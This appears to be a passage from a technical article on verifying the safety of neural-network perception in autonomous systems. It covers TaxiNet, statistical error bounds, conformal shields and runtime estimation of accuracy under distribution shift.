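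With perfect perception, a controller can therefore match any result that it achieves with a real network. If the controller cannot meet the requirements even with perfect perception, a better network will not help and the designer has to change something else. But whenever inputs of two different classes can get the same answer and the same verdict, some results can be achieved only with perfect perception.

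The last theorem shows that the best controller with an extra verifier, whatever that verifier's quality, is at least as good as the best one without it. The new controller can respond in the same way to both of the extra verifier's verdicts, and it then behaves exactly like the old one. Calinescu and colleagues therefore hold that even a useless verifier does no harm.

That argument holds only if the rates are exact. The paper's formula for them becomes exact only as the test set grows without limit, and on a real test set a useless verifier can score well by chance. Suppose a test set contains 200 collision courses and the network misses 20 of them. A verifier that decides by coin toss would accept 10 of the misses on average, a joint rate of 5%. But in about 6% of such tests it would accept six or fewer, and the measured rate would be 3% or less. The search cannot detect that this low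 rate is due to chance, so it may choose a controller that relies on the verifier, and the robot would then collide more often than the model predicts.

The risk is small for the 5,621 collision courses in the robot's printed test set, but it grows with every added verifier. The theorem guarantees only that a good controller exists. The genetic algorithm in the driver study finds approximate solutions, and it has more controllers to search with each added verifier. The theorem also does not account for the time a verifier takes to run.

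### An aircraft on a taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the same idea to a camera system for aircraft. The warehouse robot's network takes five numbers as input, whereas Boeing's experimental network TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes a colour image of the taxiway. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle, and a controller uses both estimates to steer left, right or straight on.

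Boeing supplied two safety properties. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line to remain on the taxiway, and its heading must never be off by more than 35 degrees. TaxiNet's outputs are continuous, so Păsăreanu and colleagues treated the network as a classifier by dividing its outputs into five bands for position and three for heading.

The network's design and the lack of access to its training data ruled out the usual verifiers. The verifier was instead built from patterns in the network's neuron values that occurred with large errors, meaning more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One pattern, which combines eight conditions on individual neurons, occurred in 755 images, and the network made a large error on all of them. At run time, the verifier rejects any image that matches one of the selected patterns.

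The verifier accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 test images (82.1%). The network placed the heading in the right band for 70% of all images and 76% of the accepted ones. For position, the figures were 62% and 66%. The next table breaks down the answers for heading. The first figure in each cell is for all images and the second is for accepted ones.

| True heading | Answer "left" | Answer "straight" | Answer "right" |
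|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% → 95.5% | 4.3% → 4.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% → 25.1% | 67.5% → 72.7% | 2.1% → 2.3% |
| Right | 10.7% → 4.8% | 37.7% → 32.1% | 51.6% → 63.2% |

These are conditional rates, and they are the right ones for this model because the aircraft steers only after the verifier accepts an image, and its position in the model stays the same while it waits. After a rejection, the aircraft takes another image. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts and hands over to a fail-safe such as the pilot. The robot's surroundings change while it waits, so its model needs the joint rates.

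Păsăreanu and colleagues report that the verifier lowers the probability of violating either property and that aborting is very unlikely. They print the whole model, so a reader can work through a short case by hand. In the case used here, the aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight, and the controller makes three steering decisions.

| Within three steering decisions | Without the verifier | With the verifier |
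|---|---|---|
| The aircraft leaves the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| The aircraft turns more than 35 degrees | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The verifier roughly halves both risks, although it raises overall accuracy by only a few percentage points. The calculation also shows that nearly all of the risk of leaving the taxiway arises on the right-hand side. When the aircraft is heading straight, the network often classifies it as heading left, and the controller steers right to correct. The aircraft is then to the right of the centre line and heading further right, a state the network identifies correctly only about half the time. If it misclassifies this state twice in a row, the aircraft can leave the taxiway. An engineer would struggle to find this sequence from the confusion matrix alone, but the model makes it visible and shows which errors to fix first.

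The verifier's measured benefit depends on its patterns coming from images other than the test images. Each pattern fits the images it was found in perfectly, so searching the test images for patterns would have made the verifier look better than it is. According to an appendix, the paper used "a separate set of 5554 test inputs". That number is exactly half of 11,108, so the smaller set may be part of the larger one. The word "separate" suggests otherwise, and comparing the files would settle it. The paper also kept only patterns that occurred often enough, but it doesn't state which images were used to set that limit.

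The model also treats the errors in position and heading as independent, although bad light probably affects both. More fundamentally, it assumes that the test images are independent draws from the operating conditions and that these conditions never change. Păsăreanu and colleagues regard the result as an "average-case" analysis rather than a worst-case one. They also calculated confidence intervals for a short horizon, to allow for the limited number of images. They report that Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities, and began retraining the network on the basis of the confusion matrices. This is a more modest use of the numbers than a safety case would make.

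### Separate tables for separate conditions

Conditions on a taxiway change, and this can greatly affect the network's accuracy. Watson and colleagues divided Boeing's test images into bright and dark ones. The network got the heading right in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and heading straight in the dark, the network reported a left heading more often (621 images) than it gave the correct answer (499 images). In bright light, it reported a left heading in 44 images and gave the correct answer in 964.

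The overall confusion matrix combines results from dark and daylight images. An aircraft that is in the dark now will still be in the dark a moment later, so errors accumulate. A system model that uses the overall matrix instead behaves as if the light were chosen independently for each image, so that a bad image in the dark is usually soon followed by a good one in daylight.

Watson and colleagues therefore measure a separate table for each condition and divide the journey into scenarios, each with one condition and a fixed number of steps. They summarise a scenario by a matrix A and a list b. A gives the probability of ending in each safe state, for every state in which the aircraft might start, and b gives the probability of an error along the way. For two scenarios in a row,

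A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂

The second formula adds the chance of an error in the first scenario to the chance of getting through the first and having an error in the second. The model checker has to analyse each scenario only once. This analysis took about 80 seconds for the taxiway scenarios, and combining them in any order then took little further computation.

The next table gives the results for two scenarios of 20 steps each. An error means the aircraft violates either of the two safety properties. The aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9, and the figures are calculated assuming the worst for the remaining cases.

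| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed images | Mixed images | 30.7% |

For any sequence in which the light stays the same, the mixed table gives the wrong risk, overstating it tenfold in daylight and understating it by almost half in the dark. An operator who saw only the 30.7% might abandon the system, but the separate tables suggest restricting it to daylight. All these probabilities are much higher than those for three steering decisions, probably in large part because the journey is more than ten times as long.

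A designer often does not know in what order the conditions will occur. For this case, Watson and colleagues look for a restriction on the aircraft's likely position that holds at the start of every scenario and again at its end. If the chance of an error in any one scenario is then at most ε, the chance over k scenarios in any order is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

When bright and dark scenarios could come in any order, ε was 0.306. The limit is therefore 52% for two scenarios and 84% for five, too high to support a claim of safety. For bright scenarios alone, ε can be 0.01 if the aircraft starts in a good enough position, which gives a limit of 4.9% for five scenarios.

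The same method gave more useful results for a simulated model race car that navigates by laser scanner. Each type of track segment was a scenario. The car failed with a probability of up to 33.8% on four left turns in a row but 6.9% on four right turns, and it never failed on straight segments. Watson and colleagues suggest that a designer might allow the car on a clockwise track and rework it before allowing it on a counterclockwise one.

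They advise taking the high error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because their models simplify the real systems. They also assume that the condition and the aircraft's approximate position together determine how likely each answer is. Their taxiway model has no verifier. Adding one would require accepted and rejected counts for every combination of position, heading and light, and some combinations would have very few images. Someone also has to decide in advance which conditions to separate, and fading light at dusk fits neither the bright table nor the dark one.

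## The case for bounds instead of point estimates

A test set is a sample, and a second sample from the same warehouse would give slightly different error rates. A system model that treats the measured rates as exact leaves out this variation. Păsăreanu and colleagues, who use such rates in their taxiway model, warn that the rates come without statistical guarantees and may be far from the true probabilities. On a stricter view, a measured rate counts as evidence only when reported with its uncertainty.

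Two teams might test different verifiers, one on 20 accepted collision courses and the other on 20,000. If neither team sees a miss, both measure a miss rate of 0%, and a system model would use the same rate for both verifiers. But a network that misses 14% of accepted collision courses would still pass the smaller test without a miss one time in twenty. To have the same chance of passing the larger test, a network could miss no more than 0.015%. A safety case built on bounds would quote 14% for the first verifier and 0.015% for the second.

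### An upper bound on one rate

The standard tool is the exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Let n be the number of test inputs in a group, such as the accepted collision courses, and let x be the number of mistakes among them. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which x or fewer mistakes would turn up in only 5% of tests:

Σᵢ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, with i running from 0 to x

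Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i inputs out of n. If the error rate were higher than p, a result as good as the observed one would be even less likely. The equation has no simple solution for p, but any statistics package can solve it.

For the robot's 180 misses in 2,482 accepted collision courses, the upper bound is 8.2%. The table adds some variations.

| Result | Measured rate | 95% upper bound |
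|---|---|---|
| 180 misses in 2,482 accepted collision courses | 7.3% | 8.2% |
| 64 misses in 880 (if the test set was the smaller one) | 7.3% | 8.9% |
| 180 accepted misses in all 5,621 collision courses (joint rate) | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| No misses in 2,482 | 0% | 0.12% |

The 95% describes the method. If an engineer computes many bounds this way, at most 5% of them will be too low, whatever the true rates are. It doesn't mean that this particular network has a 95% chance of a miss rate below 8.2%, although people often read the bound that way.

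For this robot, the bound differs only modestly from the point estimate, because 180 misses are enough to estimate the rate well. The bound accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the test inputs are independent and come from the same conditions as in operation, so it does not account for changes in the warehouse or for test inputs that are successive frames of one video.

### The rule of three, and what splitting costs

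Safety claims usually concern mistakes so rare that a test may contain none. With x = 0 the equation shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. A hundred inputs without a mistake support a bound of 3%, and a thousand support 0.3%.

The rule also gives how large a test must be to support a claim. To show that a network misses at most 1 in 10,000 accepted collision courses, an engineer needs about 30,000 accepted collision courses with no misses. Only 5.1% of the inputs in the robot's test set were accepted collision courses, so at that proportion the test needs about 590,000 inputs, twelve times as many as that set contains.

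The engineer can reduce this number in two ways. A simulator can produce only collision courses, and since the verifier accepts 44.2% of them, about 68,000 would be enough. The engineer can also bound the joint rate, which the robot's system model needs anyway, instead of the conditional rate. Every collision course then counts towards n, including those the verifier rejects, so 30,000 collision courses without an accepted miss are enough.

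A network with a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 test inputs without a miss. Even a network with a tenth of that miss rate would miss at least one input in about a quarter of such tests. After one miss, the bound becomes 4.7 / n, and the engineer needs about 47,000 inputs to support a claim that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000. After two misses, the engineer needs about 63,000. The engineer has to fix the size of the test in advance, because a team that keeps adding inputs until the bound looks good enough gives itself extra chances to pass by luck.

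Each further split leaves fewer images per group, which loosens the bounds. Boeing's 11,108 taxiway images cover 15 combinations of position and heading, an average of about 740 images each. Splitting these groups into bright and dark images, as Watson and colleagues recommend, and then into accepted and rejected ones leaves an average of about 66 images in each rejected group. Even if the network made no mistake of a certain kind in such a group, the bound on the rate of that mistake would be 4.5%. An engineer who wants tight bounds therefore has a reason to merge groups, even though merging hid the difference between daylight and darkness.

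### Many bounds from one test set

A safety case usually depends on more than one error rate. The driver network with two verifiers has 24 cells for mistakes. If an engineer computes a 95% upper bound for each cell, up to 1.2 of the bounds will be too low on average. If the cells were independent, the chance that at least one bound is too low could reach 71%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of bounds. Each of the 24 bounds then has at most a 0.21% chance of being too low, so the chance that any of them is too low is at most 5%, even if the cells depend on each other. The correction makes each bound grow only with the logarithm of the number of cells.

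| Bounds that must all hold | Bound after n inputs without a mistake | Inputs per group for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 / n | 30,000 |
| 24 | 6.2 / n | 62,000 |
| 50 | 6.9 / n | 69,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 / n | 99,000 |

Much of the expense of a large confusion matrix therefore comes from filling each group with enough inputs, and less from the correction.

The same arithmetic applies to tuning. A developer who keeps the best of fifty thresholds has in effect computed fifty bounds and reported the lowest. If the chosen threshold let no mistakes through, the bound corrected for this selection is 6.9 / n. Alternatively, the developer can choose the threshold on one half of the data and compute a single bound on the other half. If the threshold lets no mistakes through in either half, that bound is 3 / (n / 2) = 6 / n, so the two methods give similar bounds here. Splitting the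 data is easier to explain to a reviewer, and it also covers choices that nobody wrote down, such as a threshold the developer tried once and forgot.

### Selective classification with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv turned this reasoning into an algorithm in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The developer sets the highest acceptable error rate on accepted inputs and the permitted chance of exceeding it. The algorithm then uses binary search to find a confidence threshold. At each step it computes an exact binomial bound on the error rate among accepted inputs, then raises the threshold if the bound is above the target and lowers it if the bound is below. The search takes about log₂ m steps for m labelled inputs, or 16 steps for 49,000 inputs, so the algorithm divides the permitted chance by the number of steps.

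"Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks" reports a bound for a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With a probability of 99.9%, the error rate is at most 2% on the images the classifier accepts, which are nearly 60% of the total. An error here means that the right class was not among the network's five best guesses.

The guarantee applies to the overall error rate on accepted inputs. For the robot, this rate is 5.0%, with an upper bound of 5.2%, but the network misses 7.3% of the accepted collision courses. The two rates can differ by much more. With a guaranteed overall error rate of 2%, the network could make up to 577 mistakes on the robot's accepted inputs. If all of them were missed collision courses, the network would miss 23% of the accepted collision courses and still meet the guarantee.

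Later methods removed this restriction. *Learn then Test* (2021), by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, tests, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that it is too risky, and keeps only the thresholds for which this hypothesis is rejected. The risk can be any error rate the developer can measure, including the miss rate on collision courses. The method needs no correction for the number of thresholds if it tests them in an order fixed beforehand, starting with the strictest, and stops at the first that fails. This suits a verifier, because the developer usually knows before the test which settings are cautious.

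None of these methods makes a poor network acceptable. The robot's confidence check lowers the miss rate only from 9.5% to 7.3%. If a stricter threshold does no better, an algorithm with a target of 1% will reject almost everything or report that no threshold qualifies.

### Testing every region of the input space

A random sample can be large and still contain nothing from some small part of the input space. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues address this problem in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), a technical report on obstacle detection for freight trains that run without staff. They analyse the trained network mathematically and divide the possible images into clusters and classes according to how the network processes them. Their statistical test uses these groups to estimate the remaining probability of a wrong classification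 and an upper confidence limit for it. They argue that a test that ignores the network's internal structure cannot justify a claim to have covered the network thoroughly.

Suppose 100 regions each make up 1 in 10,000 of the images a train will encounter. A random test of 30,000 images has about a 5% chance of missing any given region, so on average it leaves five regions untested. A 95% chance of reaching all 100 requires about 76,000 images. Even then, some regions may have only one image, which gives very little information about the error rate there.

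If the test images are a random sample with the same mix as the track, the plain binomial bound on the overall error rate already allows for unseen regions. A region absent from 30,000 random images is probably rare enough to contribute little to that rate. Peleska and colleagues' approach has more to offer when the mix is uncertain, since a region that is rare in the test data may be common on another line. But it groups images by how the network processes them, and images in the same group may differ in the one respect that matters, such as whether there is a person on the track.

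### From bounds on rates to a bound on the system

A bound on one cell of a confusion matrix does not yet bound the chance of a collision. For the simple robot that drives only on an accepted "clear", the step is easy. With J₁ for the joint rate of an accepted "clear" on collision courses and J₂ for the same rate on clear encounters, the chance of a collision at one waypoint is

0.2 J₁ / (0.2 J₁ + 0.2 + 0.6 J₂)

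The chance of a collision rises with J₁ and falls with J₂, so the worst case combines the upper bound of J₁ with the lower bound of J₂. These bounds are 3.7% and 57.4%, each taken at 97.5% confidence so that both hold together with 95% confidence. The chance of a collision is then at most 1.3%, compared with the earlier estimate of 1.2%. This small difference adds up over a journey. With the bounds, the robot can pass seven waypoints and still meet its requirement of 0.9, compared with nine under the measured rates.

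The calculation still treats the 0.8 chance of meeting another machine and the 0.25 share of collision courses as exact. Calinescu and colleagues do not say how much historical data the second number is based on. If the true share were 0.30, the collision chance would be 1.4% even with the network's measured rates left uncorrected, a larger change than the entire statistical correction makes. Putting bounds only on the network's rates may therefore correct the smaller error.

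In larger models, it is not obvious whether a higher or lower error rate is worse, because a mistake can be harmful in one state and harmless in another. For their taxiway model, Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT. Its inputs are the Markov chain with a symbol in place of each measured probability, the number of test images used to measure each one, and a confidence level. From these it computes an interval for the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far. At confidence levels from 95% to 99%, the intervals were narrower with the verifier than without it.

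With a two-hour timeout, Păsăreanu and colleagues could not get the tool beyond a horizon of four steps, while the ordinary calculation with fixed rates covered 30 steps in under a tenth of a second. A newer tool, fPMC, tackles this problem, but they found it not yet mature enough for their models. They also note that the aircraft's planner sets a new waypoint at short intervals, so a short horizon is enough for one leg. But a whole taxi route has many legs, and the chance of an error grows with each.

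They also left out every transition that never occurred in the test data, because including these transitions slowed the computation. In one comparison in an appendix, the computing time rose from about 6 seconds to 141. But leaving a transition out gives it a probability of exactly zero, with no uncertainty, which is unjustified under the rule of three. If a robot is tested on 100 collision courses without an accepted miss, leaving out the transition for a miss removes every path to a collision from the model. The interval for the collision probability then runs from 0 to 0, even though the true miss rate could be 3%.

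Omitting these transitions probably did little harm in the taxiway case. None of the 2,101 test images with a left heading produced the answer "right", so the upper bound on the probability of that mistake is 0.14%. The mistake is serious because the controller would steer further left and could take the aircraft past its 35-degree limit. But an aircraft that starts with a straight heading must first turn left by mistake, which requires a misreading that occurs in 2.1% of straight-heading images. The probability of both mistakes is at most about 3 in 100,000, compared with a measured risk of 1.7% over three decisions without the verifier. In a system with a claimed risk of 1 in 100,000, the omitted transitions would make up most of the calculated risk.

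### Models that contain ranges

The intervals can also go into the model. An interval Markov decision process is a Markov model in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The model checker computes the worst-case risk over those ranges. If every range contains the true probability, the result is an upper limit on the true risk. So if the ranges all hold together with 95% confidence, the limit does too. A mistake that was never observed stays in the model, with a range from zero to its upper bound.

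Such a range has to cover both sampling error and the variation within each state of the model. The real state of a robot or an aircraft is continuous, so a model with a few discrete states lumps different situations together. The network in the earlier example misses 2% of head-on collision courses and 20% of those from the side. If the model has only one state for "collision course", a confidence interval around the average of 7.4% is too narrow, however large the test set, because the other machine may approach from the side every time. A conservative model needs either a range that extends to 20% or two separate states.

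The guarantee therefore makes the result less precise. If the model checker can use the worst value at every step, it may combine values that never occur together in practice, and the resulting bound can be too high to be useful. Smaller states make the ranges narrower but leave fewer test inputs in each state, so the statistical part of the range widens again.

A bound that is correct for the model may not hold for the real vehicle if the ranges come from a simulator and the vehicle drives outdoors. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, a 2025 verification conference paper by Peper, Miao, Mitra and Ruchkin, treats this problem as a separate step. According to the University of Florida's announcement, *new preprint unified vv for vision systems*, the method first derives safety guarantees from an uncertainty-aware model and then quantifies how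 far those guarantees apply to the real system.

### Conformal prediction and shields

Another approach leaves the confusion matrix aside and changes the network's output. In conformal prediction the network returns a set of classes, large enough to contain the true one with a chosen probability. A standard version works like this:

1. Run the network on n labelled calibration inputs that it did not see in training. For each, compute a score of 1 minus the confidence that the network gave to the true class.
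2. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new input, return every class with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

The set then contains the true class with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for any network and any sample size, provided the calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Inputs drawn independently under fixed conditions are exchangeable. A poor network still meets the guarantee, but its sets are large.

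With two classes the guarantee is easy to misread. The possible sets are "collision course", "clear", both, and occasionally neither. A natural verifier accepts when the set has exactly one member. It is tempting to conclude that, at α = 0.05, 95% of the accepted answers are right. But the 95% is an average over all inputs, and a set with both classes can never be wrong. If no sets are empty, all the mistakes fall on the sets with one member:

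error rate on accepted inputs = (share of sets that miss the true class) / (acceptance rate)

A guarantee of 95% would allow an error rate of 8.5% on accepted inputs at the robot's acceptance rate of 58.9%. If only a fifth of the sets had one member, a quarter of those sets could be wrong. The guarantee is also an average over classes, so a network could fail on every input of a class that makes up 5% of the data and still reach 95%.

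A developer can get a guarantee for each class by calibrating each one separately. This requires at least 99 calibration inputs per class for α = 0.01 and at least 199 for α = 0.005. With fewer, the position in step 2 lies beyond the end of the list, and the set must include every class to meet the guarantee.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, used such sets to restrict what an aircraft may do on a taxiway. A shield is a table of permitted actions for each state. They first build theirs as if perception were perfect. For each state and action, PRISM calculates the probability of failure within a short horizon if the aircraft takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield permits the action if this probability is at most λ. At run time, the network returns a set of possible states, and the aircraft may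 take only actions that the shield permits in all of them.

Sometimes no such action exists. If the aircraft is at the far left and heading left, it has to steer right, but if it is already heading right, steering right takes it past the limit. When the network's set contains both states, the shield permits no action. In practice the aircraft could then stop, take another image or call the pilot, much as it would after a verifier's rejection.

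The paper proves one guarantee for the whole run, and it applies only to perfect perception. An aircraft that follows the shield for n′ steps fails with a probability of at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ′

provided that it starts in a safe state and never gets stuck. The strictest setting in the experiments was λ = 0.1. The limit is then 41% for five steps and 96% for thirty. Scarbro and colleagues construct an example in which the limit is reached exactly, so nobody can lower it without further assumptions about the system.

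The guarantee for imperfect perception is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes the shield as "resulting in local safety", meaning that each permitted action is probably safe given good behaviour afterwards. The body presents this as a goal and leaves the proof to future work. The obstacle is that the calibration data may not be exchangeable with data from a shielded aircraft. The calibration images show an aircraft at random places on the taxiway, but a shielded aircraft visits some places far more often than others, and the shield itself depends on the calibration. Scarbro and colleagues propose repeating the calibration with data from the shielded aircraft, but have not yet investigated whether that would be enough.

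Their experiment replaced the aircraft with a small wheeled robot in a simulator. They collected 5,500 camera images and used 825 (15%) for calibration and another 825 for testing. The 15 states had an average of 55 calibration images each, too few for separate guarantees at the two stricter coverage levels they tried.

| Setting | Values tried |
|---|---|
| Coverage of the predicted sets (1 − α) | 95%, 99%, 99.5% |
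| Safety level of the shield (1 − λ) | 70%, 80%, 90% |
| Choice among permitted actions | Worst, random, safest |
| Length of the run | 1 to 30 steps |

Compared with an ordinary network under a shield that assumes its outputs are always correct, the conformal shield generally lowered the probability of failure. At 95% coverage, the aircraft rarely got stuck and completed more runs than the baseline. At 99% and 99.5%, it failed less often but completed fewer runs, because larger prediction sets left it stuck more often. Some of the apparent safety gain at these levels therefore comes from the aircraft stopping early.

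A model checker computed the probabilities in this comparison on the assumption that the network's measured rates on the test images were exact. So the evidence that the conformal shield helps consists of point estimates based on about 55 images per state.

### Doing without probabilities

Some researchers prefer to avoid error rates altogether. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) determines what the network would have to do for the taxiing aircraft to be safe in every case. It separates the controller and the aircraft's dynamics, which established model-checking techniques can handle, from the camera and the network. It then analyzes only the controller and dynamics to derive an assumption about the camera and network, which describes all the sequences of network outputs that keep the aircraft safe. The assumption is the weakest possible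 one, so it excludes no harmless sequences. Deriving it requires no test set, and the same assumption applies to any network.

The taxiway model that Scarbro and colleagues print is small enough to work out a similar condition by hand. It has 15 states and three steering commands, which makes 45 combinations. If the aircraft always carries out its commands, 14 of these lead straight to a failure:

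- steering left while heading left, or right while heading right (ten combinations);
- steering further outward from the far left or far right while heading straight (two);
- going straight on from the far left while heading left, or from the far right while heading right (two).

Every other combination leads to a state from which the aircraft can still recover. The aircraft therefore stays safe forever if the network never causes the controller to give one of those 14 commands. Most mistakes are harmless by this standard. On the centre line with a straight heading, the network could give any answer without causing an immediate failure.

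This is useful even to someone who plans to measure error rates, because it identifies the mistakes that need a tight bound. With fewer bounds, the correction is smaller, and testers can collect images for the dangerous states instead of covering the whole matrix. An engineer can also use the assumption as a run-time monitor. However, the aircraft's true state is unknown at run time, so a monitor that uses only the network's outputs has to reject every sequence that might be unsafe in some possible state, and it may reject many safe sequences as a result.

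A single observed violation defeats a guarantee that covers every case, and Watson and colleagues raise the same objection to contracts. TaxiNet sometimes classifies a right heading as "left", even in images that the verifier accepts, and a controller that responds by steering right gives one of the 14 forbidden commands. A worst-case analysis therefore leaves safety unproven with or without the verifier, although the verifier roughly halves the risk of turning too far. Păsăreanu and colleagues defend average-case analysis as a way to find out whether the system at least behaves safely on average.

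Advocates of probabilities can add that some random failures have causes outside the network. In Scarbro and colleagues' model, wind or a faulty actuator changes 10% of commands into different ones. Even with perfect perception, an aircraft that starts on the centre line and always chooses the best command has a 0.5% chance of turning too far within two decisions. No assumption about the network can reduce this chance to zero, so an engineer who accepts that model has to argue about how much risk is tolerable.

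## The case for updating the rates in operation

Even a carefully computed bound applies only to conditions like those of the test. A warehouse may change its lighting, a car may drive into fog, and a hospital may buy a different camera. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift, in which the joint probabilities of inputs x and true classes y differ between testing and operation.

P_test(x, y) ≠ P_operation(x, y)

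Some researchers conclude that error rates from a fixed test set describe only that test set. In their view, a safety case needs rates for the system's current conditions, so the system has to keep estimating them while it runs.

### Which changes reweighting can repair

An engineer can correct for some shifts by giving old measurements new weights, but not for all of them.

| What changes | Example | What repairs the estimate |
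|---|---|---|
| Class frequencies | More machines cross the robot's path | New class shares |
| The mix of conditions | An airport moves more flights to the evening | Separate rates for each condition, and new shares |
| Errors within a condition | A scratched lens blurs every daylight image | New labelled data |

Bayes' rule corrects for the change in class frequencies, as in the robot's predictive rates. A change in the mix of conditions needs only a weighted average, provided the engineer measured each condition separately. The taxiway network's heading accuracy is 91.25% in bright images and 53.87% in dark ones, so its overall accuracy is 72.6% if half of all taxiing takes place in the dark and 61.3% if 80% does. But reweighting the old figures can't correct for a scratched lens, which lowers the 91.25% itself.

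An operator without labels sees only the network's answers and the verifier's verdicts, but can use them to detect that the inputs have changed. The robot's verifier accepts 44.2% of collision courses and 60.8% of clear inputs, so its overall acceptance rate must lie between these figures, whatever the share of each class. If the rate settles at 35%, the inputs within at least one class must have changed, though the operator still doesn't know whether the network now makes more mistakes.

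### Estimating the share of shifted inputs from alarms

Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, estimate a network's current accuracy without labels for the inputs it receives in operation. They use an event tree, a diagram from nuclear and aerospace engineering that splits a situation into possible events and gives each branch a probability. Their tree splits inputs into familiar and shifted ones, then splits each group by whether an out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm, which corresponds to a verifier's rejection.

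1. Before deployment, the developer collects labelled familiar data and labelled shifted data. If no shifted data exist, the developer can make some, for example by adding noise to familiar images.
2. The developer measures how often the detector raises an alarm on shifted inputs (the true positive rate, TPR) and how often it stays silent on familiar ones (the true negative rate, TNR).
3. The developer measures the network's accuracy in each of the four branches.
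4. In operation, the system records the most recent verdicts, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives, and computes the share t that are alarms.
5. The system estimates the share p of shifted inputs from t, multiplies the probabilities along each branch by the accuracy at its end, and adds up the results.

The alarm share alone is a poor estimate of p, because the detector misses some shifted inputs and raises false alarms on familiar ones. Alarms come from both groups:

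t = TPR × p + (1 − TNR) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms with p gives t = (1 − TNR) + p (TPR + TNR − 1), and therefore

p = (t − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Suppose 20% of inputs raise an alarm, and the detector flags 90% of shifted inputs and passes 90% of familiar ones. Then p = (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 12.5%. Out of 1,000 inputs, 125 are shifted and cause about 112 alarms, and the 875 familiar ones cause about 88 more.

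The next table continues this example with a network that correctly classifies 93% of familiar images and 25% of shifted ones. For simplicity, the table uses one accuracy figure for each group, whether or not there is an alarm, though the method measures accuracy separately in the two cases.

| Branch | Share of inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, no alarm | 78.75% | 93% |
| Familiar, alarm | 8.75% | 93% |
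| Shifted, no alarm | 1.25% | 25% |
| Shifted, alarm | 11.25% | 25% |

The overall accuracy is 84.5%, well below the 93% that an ordinary test would have given. If every alarm triggers the fallback, the network acts on 80% of inputs and is right on 91.9% of those.

The same formula can track class frequencies. The robot's network outputs "collision course" on 90.5% of collision courses and 22.4% of clear inputs. If it gives that output in 39.4% of encounters, the true share of collision courses is (0.394 − 0.224) / (0.905 − 0.224) = 25%. This works as long as the two rates have not changed.

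A weak detector makes the estimate unstable, because the formula divides by TPR + TNR − 1. With 100 independent verdicts and both rates at 0.9, the estimate of 12.5% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. With both rates at 0.6, the standard error is 25 points, so the estimate is nearly worthless. A longer record of verdicts reduces the noise but makes the estimate respond more slowly when conditions change. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend a short record if the system has to stop as soon as its risk exceeds a limit, and a long one for judging whether deployment is worthwhile over time.

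The tree measures only overall accuracy, so engineers would have to extend it before using it to support most safety claims. They could put a full confusion matrix at the end of each branch, but would then need enough labelled shifted data to fill all four matrices.

### Five datasets and a medical example

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested the method on five image collections, treating images from other places, cameras or styles as shifted. The last column gives the balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and TNR) of the best detector they tried.

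| Dataset | Content | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, shifted | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCT | Wildlife camera traps | 91% | 31% | 0.89 |
| NICO++ | Objects in different surroundings | 94% | 24–27% | 0.90 |
| Office-31 | Office objects, different cameras | 39% | 5% | 0.89 |
| Office-Home | Objects in photos, art and clip art | 40% | 11–30% | 0.61 |
| Polyps | Colonoscopy images | 87% | 33–74% | 0.75 |

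The polyp network marks the outline of a growth, and an answer counts as correct if the overlap score between the marked and true areas exceeds 0.5. The networks for Office-31 and Office-Home would be unfit for any safety function, but they are still useful for testing whether the method predicts accuracy.

The experiments simulated operation by mixing shifted images into a stream at a chosen rate. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues compared their estimate with a baseline that always reports the accuracy on familiar validation data. Their method was usually no better than the baseline when few images were shifted, but its error was often at least ten times smaller when many were. The abstract gives a typical error of 1 to 10 percentage points, though the conclusion gives "upwards of 0.1". Even an error of 1 point is large for a safety case. The robot's joint rate of accepted misses is only 3.2%,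 and an estimate that is off by 1 point could not support a claim of one mistake in 10,000 inputs.

Many of the results also come from batches of up to 64 images, each batch entirely familiar or entirely shifted. A batch counted as correct if its accuracy reached the level that 99% of familiar validation batches reach, so these results don't measure the error rate on a single image. When batches mixed familiar and shifted images, the errors grew so much that processing one image at a time was generally better. The single-image results are the relevant ones for a robot that acts on individual inputs.

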